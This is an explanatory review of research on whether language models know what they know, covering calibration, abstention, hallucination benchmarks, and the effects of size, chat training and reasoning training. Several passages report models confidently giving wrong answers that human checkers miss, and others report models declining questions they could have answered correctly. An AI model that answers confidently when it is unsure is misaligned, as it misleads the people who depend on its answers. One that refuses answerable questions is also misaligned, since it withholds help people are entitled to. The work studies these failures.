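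The five tests covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and text editing, each with 15 wordings of the instructions. The researchers sorted replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Early models often avoided questions they couldn't handle. Larger models with more post-training gave more correct answers, but they also gave plausible wrong answers to many questions that early models had avoided. On difficult questions, people checking the answers often missed these errors.

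The larger models also did not become reliable on easy questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. No LLaMA model got 60% of even the easiest questions right, after scores on the science test were adjusted for lucky guesses.

Two features of the study complicate its account of size. The GPT models changed in size and post-training together, so their results can't separate the two effects. BLOOM and LLaMA allow a cleaner comparison because they include base and tuned versions of the same size, with six such pairs in BLOOM and three in LLaMA. The study also counts any text that fails to answer the question as avoidant, so a small base model that produced an unrelated continuation was grouped with one that admitted it didn't know. Some of the drop in avoidance may therefore reflect fewer incoherent responses rather than less caution.

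Zhou and colleagues scored the models' replies and did not measure their confidence. Their "prudence" score is the share of replies that are correct or avoidant, so a model could maximise it by never answering. A fall in prudence shows that people will get more wrong answers, but not that the models have become worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

### Knowing when to stop

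A model can also misjudge how much it remembers about a subject. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* using invented diaries, so that nothing in a model's earlier training could help. They created up to 64,000 diarists, each with one to eight entries. Each entry had a heading, such as "Tom's Diary Entry 1", and up to eight lines of detail, such as "Time: Morning".

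Each entry was a separate training document. For 90% of the diarists, the models also trained on a request to recall all of that person's entries in order, followed by the complete answer. The researchers tested the models on some of the remaining diarists. The models had seen every entry by these diarists, but never all of them together and never with a count. An answer was right only if it reproduced every entry exactly and then stopped. If a model stopped too soon, it left out something it had learned, and if it continued too long, it had to invent an entry.

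The different numbers of entries were equally common, so a model with perfect recall that stopped at random would be right about one time in eight, or 12.5%. Small models did seem to stop at random. Larger ones increasingly recalled the right number, but the size at which this began depended on the family and on the number of diarists in the training data:

- OPT, Meta's series, succeeded early. Its 125-million-parameter model kept improving as the data grew and reached 92% with 32,000 diarists.
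- Pythia, a series built for research on training, needed larger models. Its 160-million-parameter version did far worse than the 125-million-parameter OPT on the largest datasets.
- Flan-T5, from Google, began to improve only at 783 million parameters, and only on the two largest datasets it could be tested on.

To look for the cause, Prato and colleagues took a small model from each family, replaced its pretrained weights with random ones and trained it on the diaries from scratch. These are the scores with 32,000 diarists:

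| Model | Starting from random weights | Starting from pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Small | 12.1% | 13.1% |
| Pythia-70M | 45.5% | 21.6% |
| OPT-125M | 82.2% | 91.9% |

The smallest Pythia did better without its pretraining, so its architecture can't fully explain its low score. Its pretrained weights apparently made memorising the training examples easier than learning a rule that worked for new diarists. It is still unknown why this didn't happen in larger Pythia models.

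From either starting point, Flan-T5 scored close to the 12.5% expected from stopping at random, which suggests a problem with the architecture or the training settings. Unlike the other two, it splits its parameters about equally between an encoder, which reads the request, and a decoder, which writes the answer, so its decoder is only about half as large as the model's total size implies. All the Flan-T5 models were nearly perfect when the researchers put each person's entries into one training document. They could store and recite the text, but failed to gather it from separate documents.

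The comparison isn't exact, since OPT-125M is larger than Pythia-70M. The models also trained on the diaries so many times that they may have lost much of their general ability. The experiment shows that models of these sizes can learn to judge how much they remember, but not that released models of the same sizes do so for what they read in pretraining.

### Below a billion parameters

*Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) tested whether the smallest models have some signal of uncertainty without such training. It used multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions on four models with 360 million to 1 billion parameters.

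The study measured uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one option and rises as it spreads out:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Token entropy applies this formula to the model's choice of the next token, while semantic entropy applies it to whole answers from repeated runs. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B answered D to a question whose correct answer was B, with a token entropy of 0.000. When asked five times, it answered D, A, B, D and C, which gives a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits.

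Token entropy was nearly zero in 32 of 35 combinations of model pair and test, whether the answers were right or wrong. Mudgal concludes that token entropy is useless in models this small, but that disagreement between answers can still reveal uncertainty. The example is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, because a model that gave D a probability above 99.9% should have answered D almost every time. The near-zero values may therefore partly reflect how the study computed them.

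To test whether disagreement was useful, the study passed questions with high semantic entropy to a larger model. SmolLM2-360M gained 26 percentage points on average when the larger model was Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, but only 3 points when it was SmolLM2-1.7B, so much of the benefit evidently came from the larger model. On one test, 80% of the questions went to Phi-3.5-mini, which would have raised the score even if the questions had been chosen at random. None of the study's seven methods chose questions at random, so it did not make that comparison. Gemma3-1B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, so disagreement provided no signal.

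The samples were also small, at 20 to 50 questions for each combination. SmolLM2-360M scored 70% on one test of pronoun resolution in the first pairing and 40% in the second, before any question went to a larger model. Differences of that size between runs could hide or create most of the reported effects. The study gives some reason to think that disagreement can be informative in models below a billion parameters, but it can't show how that signal changes with size.

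### Better ranking, fewer abstentions

The Qwen2.5 series covers a much wider range of sizes. Fu and colleagues asked six of its models whether they could answer factual questions correctly, then compared those replies with the models' actual answers. The results below come from before the team trained the models further. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Parameters | Answers correct | AUROC | Says "yes" when its answer is wrong | Says "no" when its answer is right | Says "yes" overall |
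|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20% | 0.519 | 28% | 85% | 25% |
| 1.5 billion | 35% | 0.529 | 56% | 38% | 58% |
| 3 billion | 39% | 0.739 | 8% | 68% | 17% |
| 7 billion | 53% | 0.724 | 51% | 20% | 66% |
| 14 billion | 66% | 0.762 | 50% | 19% | 70% |
| 32 billion | 68% | 0.819 | 62% | 8% | 82% |

The two smallest models were barely better than chance at judging which questions they could answer. The 3-billion-parameter model was much better, although it answered only slightly more questions correctly than the 1.5-billion one. Above that size, AUROC rose more slowly, with a small dip at 7 billion. In a second set of tests, which required answers to match the reference exactly, the AUROCs from the smallest model to the largest were 0.523, 0.527, 0.724, 0.735, 0.756 and 0.812. The jump between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters appeared again, but the dip did not, so it was probably noise.

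Fu and colleagues also tested two sizes of LLaMA-2, an older family, and obtained AUROCs of 0.520 at 7 billion parameters and 0.525 at 13 billion, both close to chance. Three billion parameters is therefore not a general threshold, since the larger LLaMA-2 model has more than four times as many parameters as the 3-billion Qwen model.

Within Qwen2.5, larger models were better at ranking questions but mostly less likely to say "no" when asked whether they could answer. The 3-billion-parameter model claimed that it could answer 17% of the questions, and the 32-billion-parameter model claimed 82%. Accuracy rose less, from 39% to 68%. For every 100 questions, the smaller model made about 5 false claims that it knew the answer, and the larger made about 20. The larger model was therefore less reliable by the number of false claims, but had better self-knowledge by AUROC.

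The *Nature* study may be compatible with Anthropic's earlier results because the two measured different things. Kadavath and colleagues measured how well models ranked their answers or questions, and never required them to abstain. Zhou and colleagues counted how often models avoided a question or got it wrong, which depends on the threshold for answering as well as the ranking. A larger model can rank better and still make more errors if its threshold is too low.

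The threshold for answering "yes" is also only loosely tied to size. The share of "yes" replies goes from 25% to 58%, down to 17% and back up to 66%, even though accuracy rises at every step. Fu and colleagues counted a reply as "yes" whenever "yes" was more probable than "no". A model that tends to favor either word can therefore seem overconfident or overcautious, however well its probabilities separate the questions it can answer from those it can't. Requiring a higher probability of "yes" would turn some of the 32-billion-parameter model's false claims into abstentions, but it would also lose some right answers. Because this model has a higher AUROC than the 3-billion one, it should, on average over possible thresholds, lose a smaller share of its right answers for the same reduction in false claims.

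The same model can appear overconfident on one set of questions and overcautious on another. On 1,000 trivia questions, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered "yes" for 68% of those it got wrong. Fu and colleagues then tested it on SelfAware, this time judging it against its own answers and counting every unanswerable question as wrong. It answered "yes" for only 10% of the questions it got wrong, but "no" for 61% of those it got right. The AUROC changed much less, from 0.69 on the trivia questions to 0.77 on SelfAware, where many of the questions it should decline are easy to recognise by type.

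## The same model before and after chat and reasoning training

In the *Nature* study, the GPT models' size and post-training changed together. A paired comparison avoids this by testing the same model before and after a stage of training. Size and pretraining text stay the same, so a difference in self-knowledge should come from the later training. But the difference can also come from the test, since a base model may respond to a question with blank lines or more questions, which a grader will count as wrong.

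### Chat training and calibration

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional subjects, and compared the probabilities it assigned to its answers with how often they were right. The base model's expected calibration error was 0.007, close to perfect. After post-training, it was 0.074. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory predicts this loss of calibration. But OpenAI's plots show only calibration, so the post-trained model may still have given its right answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones as reliably as before.

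In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues looked for a better measure of confidence in chat models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude. They asked each model to state the probability that its answer was right, and compared this with how likely the model was to give that answer, which they estimated from repeated samples. The stated probabilities were usually better calibrated, often with about half the calibration error.

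That comparison is between two signals in the same chat model and includes no base model, so it doesn't show that chat training made stated confidence accurate. Chat training may have created some of the advantage by making the other signal worse.

### A right answer that was available but not given

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) looked at this damage more closely in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, each in a base version and an "instruct" version trained to follow instructions. Each model answered 3,000 short factual questions.

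The analysis concerns the moment of commitment, when a model writes the first token of its answer. If the prompt asks for a short answer, an instruct model does this at the start of its reply. At that step, Yeom and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin an accepted form of the right answer:

$$P_{\text{mass}} = \sum_{v \in S} P(v \mid \text{question})$$

Here *S* is the set of those first tokens. If the right answer is Saint Petersburg, *S* includes "Saint" and "St". A model can give these tokens substantial probability and still begin its answer with "Mos", for Moscow.

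In a similar case from the paper, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. "Saint" had a probability of 0.244, "C" 0.131 and "St" 0.115. Together with some less likely forms, these totaled 0.501. "Mos" had only 0.312, but it was the most likely single token, so greedy decoding chose it.

Yeom and colleagues call a wrong answer a commitment failure if the right answer had a probability mass of at least 0.2. Among instruct models, commitment failures made up 16% of wrong answers at the smallest size in each family, 41% in the largest Qwen model and 47% in the largest Llama model. The rate rose with size at every cutoff from 0.1 to 0.4, although the largest Qwen model belongs to an older generation than the others.

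The percentages probably overstate how often the model had the right answer and failed to give it, as the term suggests it did, because the measure looks only at the first token. If the right answer is Adam Smith and the model writes Adam Levine, the probability of "Adam" counts towards the right answer even if the model assigned no probability to "Smith". The figures below, calculated from the paper's counts, show where the replies departed from the right answer, as shares of all wrong answers.

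| Instruct model | Departed at first token | Departed at second token | Departed later | All commitment failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 3% | 8% | 6% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6% | 8% | 27% | 41% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3% | 5% | 7% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10% | 6% | 31% | 47% |

Most of the rise comes from replies that departed after the second token, and it is unclear what these replies are. One of the paper's examples is the answer "George Washington Carver" when the right answer is George Washington. But the researchers scored replies by matching their text against a list of accepted answers, and the usual form of that check would accept this reply because it contains "George Washington". Some of the late departures may therefore be right answers worded in a way the list didn't include. Counting right answers as wrong could also produce a rise with model size, since larger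 models give more right answers.

The clearest cases, in which the first token was wrong, also became more common as model size increased, but they account for only 3% to 10% of wrong answers.

In these cases, the large instruct models were more confident in the wrong first token than their base versions, even though the right answer also had a fair amount of probability. The average probability of the wrong first token rose with size from 0.31 to 0.57 in the Qwen instruct models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the Llama ones, but stayed near 0.30 in the base models.

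The commitment failures are already present before chat training. They made up 42% of wrong answers in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen base model and 41% in its instruct version. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the figures were 40% and 47%.

In the large instruct models, right answers rarely lost because their probability was split among several spellings, as the Saint Basil's case suggests can happen. In 82% of Qwen2.5-72B's first-token failures, a single form held at least 95% of the right answer's probability. The wrong token typically had 1.65 times the probability of all the right forms combined.

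When the researchers grouped spellings of the same answer before choosing, they corrected only about 2% of these failures in the largest instruct models and about 6% in the base versions. They also report that the probability mass on the right answer was less concentrated in failures than in correct replies with "matched" mass. But the two groups were far from matched in the model they examined most closely, where the mass averaged about 0.26 for failures and 0.79 for correct replies.

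Results for full-sentence answers are inconsistent. When the reply was wrong, one analysis found an average probability mass of 0.77 on the right answer, while another found almost none.

In any case, this mass is not a signal that a model or its user could act on, because calculating it requires the right answer. The probability of the words that the model generated doesn't have this problem, and Yeom and colleagues report how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. The four small Qwen base models got only 1% to 3% of the questions right, partly because they tended to start with blank lines. That leaves five usable pairs:

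| Model | AUROC, base version | AUROC, instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.755 | 0.735 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.781 | 0.776 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.812 | 0.740 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.745 | 0.719 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.776 | 0.705 |

Discrimination was lower after chat training in all five pairs, though by only 0.005 in one. This adds to the GPT-4 result, because rescaling confidence scores can't restore a lost ranking. The instruct versions also got more questions right, so the two versions of each model had slightly different sets of errors to rank.

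These AUROCs don't improve steadily with size, unlike the answerability judgements of the Qwen2.5 series. In both Llama columns, the AUROC is lower at 70 billion parameters than at 1 billion. Evidently, a larger model can be better at judging whether it can answer a question even if its word probabilities don't predict its errors any better.

### What base models write when they don't know

If a base model's probabilities contain information about what it knows, its words might too. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested this in eight base models with 110 million to 1.56 billion parameters. They trained one themselves, entirely on Classical Chinese. The others were four sizes of GPT-2, trained on English web pages, and three Japanese models.

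They first compared the models' perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, on real historical events and invented ones, such as a campaign by the Tang general Li Jing against the Arab Empire. The Chinese model's average perplexity was 31 on real events and 75 on invented ones. The difference also appeared in the largest Japanese model and in all four GPT-2 models, where the ratio of invented to real perplexity grew with model size from 1.7 to 2.5. This shows that most of these models could distinguish familiar facts from unfamiliar claims, although perplexity on a prompt isn't a judgement about the model's own answer.

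The researchers then asked questions on familiar and unfamiliar subjects, sampled at least 30 replies to each, and counted expressions of doubt such as "I don't know" and "perhaps". These appeared in 8.3% of the Chinese model's replies on familiar subjects and 3.5% on unfamiliar ones. Self-knowledge would produce the opposite pattern. In classical Chinese texts, officials often begin with "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed answer. The model had apparently learned this polite phrasing and the kinds of question that call for it.

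The GPT-2 models expressed doubt about 4% of the time on both kinds of question, and the Japanese models almost never did. The largest GPT-2 completed "The population of Mars is approximately" with "6.6 billion people". Chen and colleagues attribute these rates to the training text, since web pages hedge occasionally and encyclopedias hardly ever do. Their explanation agrees with Kalai and colleagues' theoretical model, which also reproduces how often writers admit ignorance.

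The samples are too small to establish this firmly. The English test had 10 familiar and 20 unfamiliar questions, and the Japanese test had five of each. The Chinese result comes from seven checkpoints of one training run, and Chen and colleagues call it suggestive. The largest GPT-2 did express doubt more often on unfamiliar subjects (4.7%) than on familiar ones (2.7%). The difference was not statistically significant, but a test this small could easily miss a real effect.

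The paper also concludes that models need explicit training to admit ignorance. This inference is plausible, but the researchers didn't test a post-trained version of any of these models.

### Reasoning training

Some published results suggest that reasoning training improves a model's self-knowledge, and others suggest that it makes it worse. The training might help because a long chain of thought gives the model a chance to detect its own uncertainty, but it may also reward guessing, as right-or-wrong grading does.

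OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) gave results on PersonQA, its own set of questions about public figures. The earlier model o1 got 47% right and had a hallucination rate of 16%, compared with 59% and 33% for o3, and 36% and 48% for o4-mini. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, so it made more right and more wrong ones.

These rates appear to be shares of all questions, unlike the hallucination rate defined earlier. If so, o1 left 37% of the questions unanswered and o3 left 8%. Per 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones than o1. A lower threshold for answering could explain much of that change. The comparison can't show the effect of reasoning training because all three models are reasoning models.

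Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) came closer to a paired test in *AbstentionBench*. They collected 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline, for example because the answer is unknown, the question leaves out necessary information or its premise is false. Models with reasoning training abstained 24% less on average than their counterparts without it, even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. The main measure, how often models abstained when they should have, can't by itself distinguish a model that is worse at recognising such questions from one that is more inclined to answer everything.

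Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) reported a more favourable result in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They asked six reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts to answer questions from six datasets and state how confident they were. The reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The reasoning models' calibration improved as the chain of thought went on, and got worse when the researchers removed passages in which the model considered alternatives or backtracked, so the reasoning seems to have contributed to the improvement.

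This doesn't contradict Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that chain of thought breaks calibration. They explain that finding by what a model can predict before it starts reasoning, whereas the reasoning models in Yoon and colleagues' study stated their confidence after reasoning, when they could take into account how it had gone.

### Turning reasoning on and off

Some models can answer with or without a chain of thought, so researchers can compare the two modes while changing little else. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) makes 30 such comparisons, using a benchmark of 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. These comparisons show the effect of reasoning before an answer. Measuring the effect of reasoning training would require a comparison with a model from before that training.

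Reasoning improved accuracy in 18 of the 30 pairs, by an average of 2.3 percentage points across all of them. The average conceals large differences:

- DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17.3 points. On the second most obscure tier, its accuracy went from 16.5% to 46.4%.
- Claude Opus 4.1 gained 14.6 points.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11.0 points.

Across the pairs, the benefit of reasoning was largest on questions of medium difficulty and disappeared on the most obscure tier. Li takes this as a sign that reasoning helps a model retrieve facts but can't supply facts it never stored. He attributes the losses largely to models declining more questions when they reasoned.

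Li's scoring gives no points for either a refusal or a wrong answer, so the results measure accuracy, not self-knowledge. They do suggest that the extra caution led to fewer correct answers. If refusals explain most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's drop in accuracy, the model declined many questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. But the same refusals may have prevented even more wrong answers, in which case the model's self-knowledge could have been good.

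Fu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write out solutions to mathematical problems, then cut each solution off at successive points. At each point, they asked the model whether it could solve the problem correctly and calculated its answerability score. As the solution grew, the score moved towards 1 on problems where the model's final judgement was "yes" and towards 0 where it was "no".

The AUROC in this experiment rose too, but unlike the AUROCs elsewhere, it measures how well the score at each point predicted the model's own final "yes" or "no", regardless of whether the solution was correct. A model that gradually became certain of wrong solutions could produce the same rise. The experiment therefore shows that reasoning makes the judgement firmer, but not that the judgement becomes more accurate. It also used a single chat model, so it can't show what reasoning training changes.

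A separate test of Qwen3-8B, a newer model, by Fu and colleagues gives a reason for doubt. They had the model reason before answering trivia questions, and varied the answerability score it needed in order to answer. Without further training, the accuracy of the model's remaining answers hardly changed when the required score was higher. It would have improved if the score had distinguished the questions the model could answer from those it couldn't.

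### Why the results disagree

The studies of reasoning measured different things, and all of their results could be true of one model. Suppose that a model faces the same 100 questions before and after reasoning training, with these invented results:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 50 |
| Wrong | 20 | 40 |
| Abstained | 40 | 10 |
| Stated confidence | 90% for all 60 answers | 80% for 50 answers, of which 40 are right; 25% for the other 40, of which 10 are right |

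Accuracy rises from 40% to 50% after training, as it did in the more successful of Li's pairs. Before training, the model stated 90% confidence in every answer, which was 23 points too high. After training, its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated and separates right answers from wrong ones. But the model abstains much less and gives twice as many wrong answers, as in *AbstentionBench* and in the step from o1 to o3.

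After training, the model is better at reporting its confidence but doesn't use it to decide whether to answer. If it withheld the 40 answers it rates at 25%, 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones would remain, which is better than before training.

Rewards for right answers could produce this combination. A wrong answer and an abstention both earn nothing, so training lowers how confident the model must be before it answers. The model also learns to check its steps and compare alternatives, because this leads to more right answers, and those habits give it more evidence to use when it is asked how sure it is. None of these studies tests this explanation directly.

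The timing of the question also matters. Yoon and colleagues' models stated their confidence after reasoning, whereas an answerability judgement requires a model to predict how well it will do. Qwen3-8B's failure shows that a reasoning model can still be poor at such predictions.

The kinds of question also differ. Many questions in *AbstentionBench* have a defect that a careful reader could spot, such as a missing quantity in a math problem. A model trained on problems that always have a solution may learn to supply the missing quantity itself. This failure to examine the question could get worse even as the model gets better at judging whether it remembers a particular fact.

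## Benchmark comparisons of released models

Researchers can compare models before and after post-training mainly when the models are open, because the developers of GPT, Claude and Gemini rarely release the base versions. Benchmarks instead compare many released models on the same questions. They can show how large the differences between families are and whether those differences persist from one set of questions to another. They can't show why two families differ, because the models differ in size, training text and post-training all at once.

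### SimpleQA and its three grades

OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, in 2024. A grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Unlike a plain accuracy score, these grades show how often a model declines to answer and what share of its attempts are correct.

If a model declined questions at random, its share of right answers among attempts would be about the score it would get by answering everything. If that share is too high to be a believable score on the full set of questions, the model must have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong.

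The numbers for such a check come from a 2026 experiment in which Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models on SimpleQA. The last three columns are calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers, without the consistency check.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Right among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 97% | 72% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 92% | 51% |
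| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 86% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 48% | 55% |

Claude Opus 4.5 has by far the lowest hallucination rate. If it had picked its 33% at random, it would have scored about 55% by answering everything, which is plausible given GPT-5's 49%. The figures therefore show that Claude was more cautious, but not whether it declined the right questions.

SimpleQA's summary score, F, also gives less weight to caution than it may seem to. It is the harmonic mean of the share right overall and the share right among attempts. With *c* right answers, *A* attempts and *N* questions, this simplifies to:

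$$F = \frac{2c}{N + A}$$

One more guess raises F whenever its chance of being right is above F/2. GPT-5's F in the table is 0.51, so any guess with more than about a 25% chance of being right would raise its score. Jackson and colleagues built AA-Omniscience around a measure that penalizes guessing more heavily.

### AA-Omniscience at its launch

AA-Omniscience comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, tested them on models from several developers and removed those that were too easy or ambiguous. Each question has one short answer, such as a date, a name or a number. For example, one answer is the energy content of coal coke, in million British thermal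 units per short ton, to one decimal place.

The prompt names the topic and instructs models to answer without explanation and to say they don't know rather than answer wrongly. Models have no search tools.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash grades the replies, because it agreed with human graders more closely than the other models that Jackson and colleagues tried. For the coal question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect and "I'm not certain" is not attempted. Under the grader's instructions, hedged guesses also count as not attempted, so they receive neither the credit for a right answer nor the penalty for a wrong one. For example, if a model replies that it doesn't know who devised a certain thought experiment but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the grade is "not attempted", although Ginet is the right answer.

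The main score, the Omniscience Index, gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for anything else, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The prompt doesn't mention this penalty, so each model has to set its own confidence threshold for answering.

When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. The table shows four of the 36. The paper reports each model's accuracy and its hallucination rate or index, and the remaining figures are calculated from those.

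| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Index | Right among right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 4.8 | 54% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | about 0 | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | about −6 | 42% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | about −10 | 44% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy of all 36 models, but GPT-5 gave 10 more wrong answers per 100 questions than Grok 4. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first despite slightly lower accuracy because it declined to answer more often.

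The check for random abstention is more informative here than it was on SimpleQA. If Opus 4.1 had declined questions at random, it would have scored about 54% by answering everything, 15 points above the best of the 36 models. Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model judging by Anthropic's naming, would have scored about 42%, also above all 36. Neither score is plausible, so both models must have had at least some ability to recognize and decline questions they were less likely to get right. The check provides little evidence about GPT-5, because the model declined so few questions that random abstention would imply a score of only 44%.

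Haiku's hallucination rate of 26% doesn't show how well it distinguishes questions it can get right from those it can't. If Haiku would get 17% of the questions right when forced to answer them all, then it answered 94% of the questions it could get right and 27% of the others, which is good self-knowledge. If it would get 30% right, then it answered 53% of the questions it could get right and 31% of the others, which is mediocre. The hallucination rate is 26% in both cases, and AA-Omniscience has no second run with compulsory answers to distinguish them.

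General ability predicted these results poorly. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b scored well on Artificial Analysis' broad index of ability but had high hallucination rates. Llama 3.1 405B did better on the Omniscience Index than the newer Kimi K2 Thinking. Among open models, accuracy rose with size, but the hallucination rate showed no consistent trend, and some small models beat much larger ones.

The best model also depended on the subject. Claude Opus 4.1 led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science and mathematics but sixteenth overall. The index measures both knowledge and caution, so these differences may come mainly from what each model had learned.

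Two features of the design could affect the ranking. GPT-5 wrote the questions, which might help models from its own family. The difficulty filter favored questions that the models used for filtering couldn't answer, which might lower those models' scores. Chance matters less, because scores barely changed across ten repeated runs of a sample of models.

### A higher score with a higher hallucination rate

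Scores rose quickly after the launch. By early September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest index in Jackson and colleagues' standings, at 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 43. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%.

These two figures imply that Fable 5.1 got about 24% of the questions wrong, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 4.1 at the launch. Its index was higher mostly because it answered more questions correctly, and partly because it made fewer errors. Its hallucination rate was also higher, at about 73% compared with 49%, because the rate counts errors only among questions that a model didn't get right, and Fable 5.1 had about half as many of those. Comparing the hallucination rates alone could therefore mislead readers about which model gives wrong answers more often.

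At the other extreme, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate in September, at 1%. The next lowest was 12%. Without knowing the model's accuracy, we can't tell whether it declines mainly the questions it would get wrong or, like Model C in the invented example, declines nearly everything.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from *AA-Omniscience*, creating v1.1. Most models scored lower as a result, so v1.1 scores aren't comparable with earlier scores. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate at 4%, followed by Carbon at 11%.

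Carbon's score and rate imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 got 68% right and about 22% wrong. Per 100 questions, Carbon gave about 9 fewer right answers and 17 fewer wrong ones.

Carbon's result is the clearest sign of self-knowledge in any of these standings. Random abstention can't explain it, because that would imply Carbon could get 93% right by answering everything, and no model in the standings exceeds 68%. If Carbon could get 70% right, it answered about 84% of the questions it could get right and 15% of those it couldn't, which would be strong discrimination on difficult questions. The exact percentages depend on the assumed 70%, but the conclusion holds unless Carbon could answer far more questions correctly than the other models.

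Argon's rate was even lower, but it can have answered at most about 49% of the questions correctly, since its score isn't among the three highest. It probably gave about 2 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with Carbon's 5, but also at least 9 fewer right ones. With a one-point penalty for errors, Argon therefore does worse than Carbon. A user might prefer Argon if an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good.

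### Knowledge follows size, but declining doesn't

Li designed Incompressible Knowledge Probes to estimate the size of models whose developers haven't disclosed it. The idea is that a model can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as the year a small town was founded, so it must use some of its parameters to store it. The more such facts a model gets right, the larger it probably is.

He sorted the 1,400 questions into seven tiers using six models of increasing ability. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second doesn't. The first tier includes a question about the capital of Norway, the fifth has one about when Eliot, Maine, was founded, and the seventh has one about which river the Bolshaya Khopa flows into. Many of the harder questions name a computer scientist and ask for that person's field and one paper, system, institution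 or co-author.

The general prompt asks for direct and concise answers. Only the questions about researchers include an instruction to say so if the model doesn't know the person. Gemini 3 Flash grades each reply as correct, wrong or a refusal, with half credit for naming a researcher's field without valid evidence. Li dropped 89 questions as ambiguous or faulty and tested 201 models on the rest.

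Among 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, size predicted accuracy closely:

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.242 + 0.159\,\log_{10} N$$

*N* is the number of parameters in billions. The formula predicts 40% accuracy for a model with 10 billion parameters, 56% for 100 billion and 72% for a trillion. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.91). This somewhat overstates the fit, because Li excluded some models that refused excessively or had lost accuracy in post-training.

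Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their parameters for each token. Their total number of parameters predicted accuracy better (R² 0.67) than the number used per token (R² 0.41). Newer models answered about as many of these factual questions correctly as older models of the same size. At a given size, accuracy rose by about 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

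Models differed far more in what they did when they lacked an answer. For the three hardest tiers, Li reports wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and refusals combined. This share averaged 11% for Claude models and was 89% to 97% for Google's small Gemma models, 98% to 99% for GPT-4.1 and its mini version, and 3% to 4% for the mini and nano versions of GPT-5. Li calls this rate a vendor's signature.

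Some of those figures don't match his definition. His detailed results put Gemini 3 Flash at about 96%, not the 35% in his text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 28%, not 10%. The lower figures seem to be shares of all replies, including correct ones. Under his definition, the average for Claude is about 18%, not 11%, with a range from 1% to 45%. The table applies one definition throughout. Its values are approximate because of the half credits and the rounding in his results.

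| Model | Right, three hardest tiers | Wrong | Wrong as share of replies that weren't right |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 41% | 12% | 21% |
| o3 | 49% | 30% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 49% | 98% |
| GPT-5 mini | 12% | 4% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 21% | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 36% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6% | 3% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34% | 30% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20% | 7% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57% | 13% | 31% |
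| Gemini 3 Flash | 67% | 32% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 9% | 28% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3% | 23% | 23% |
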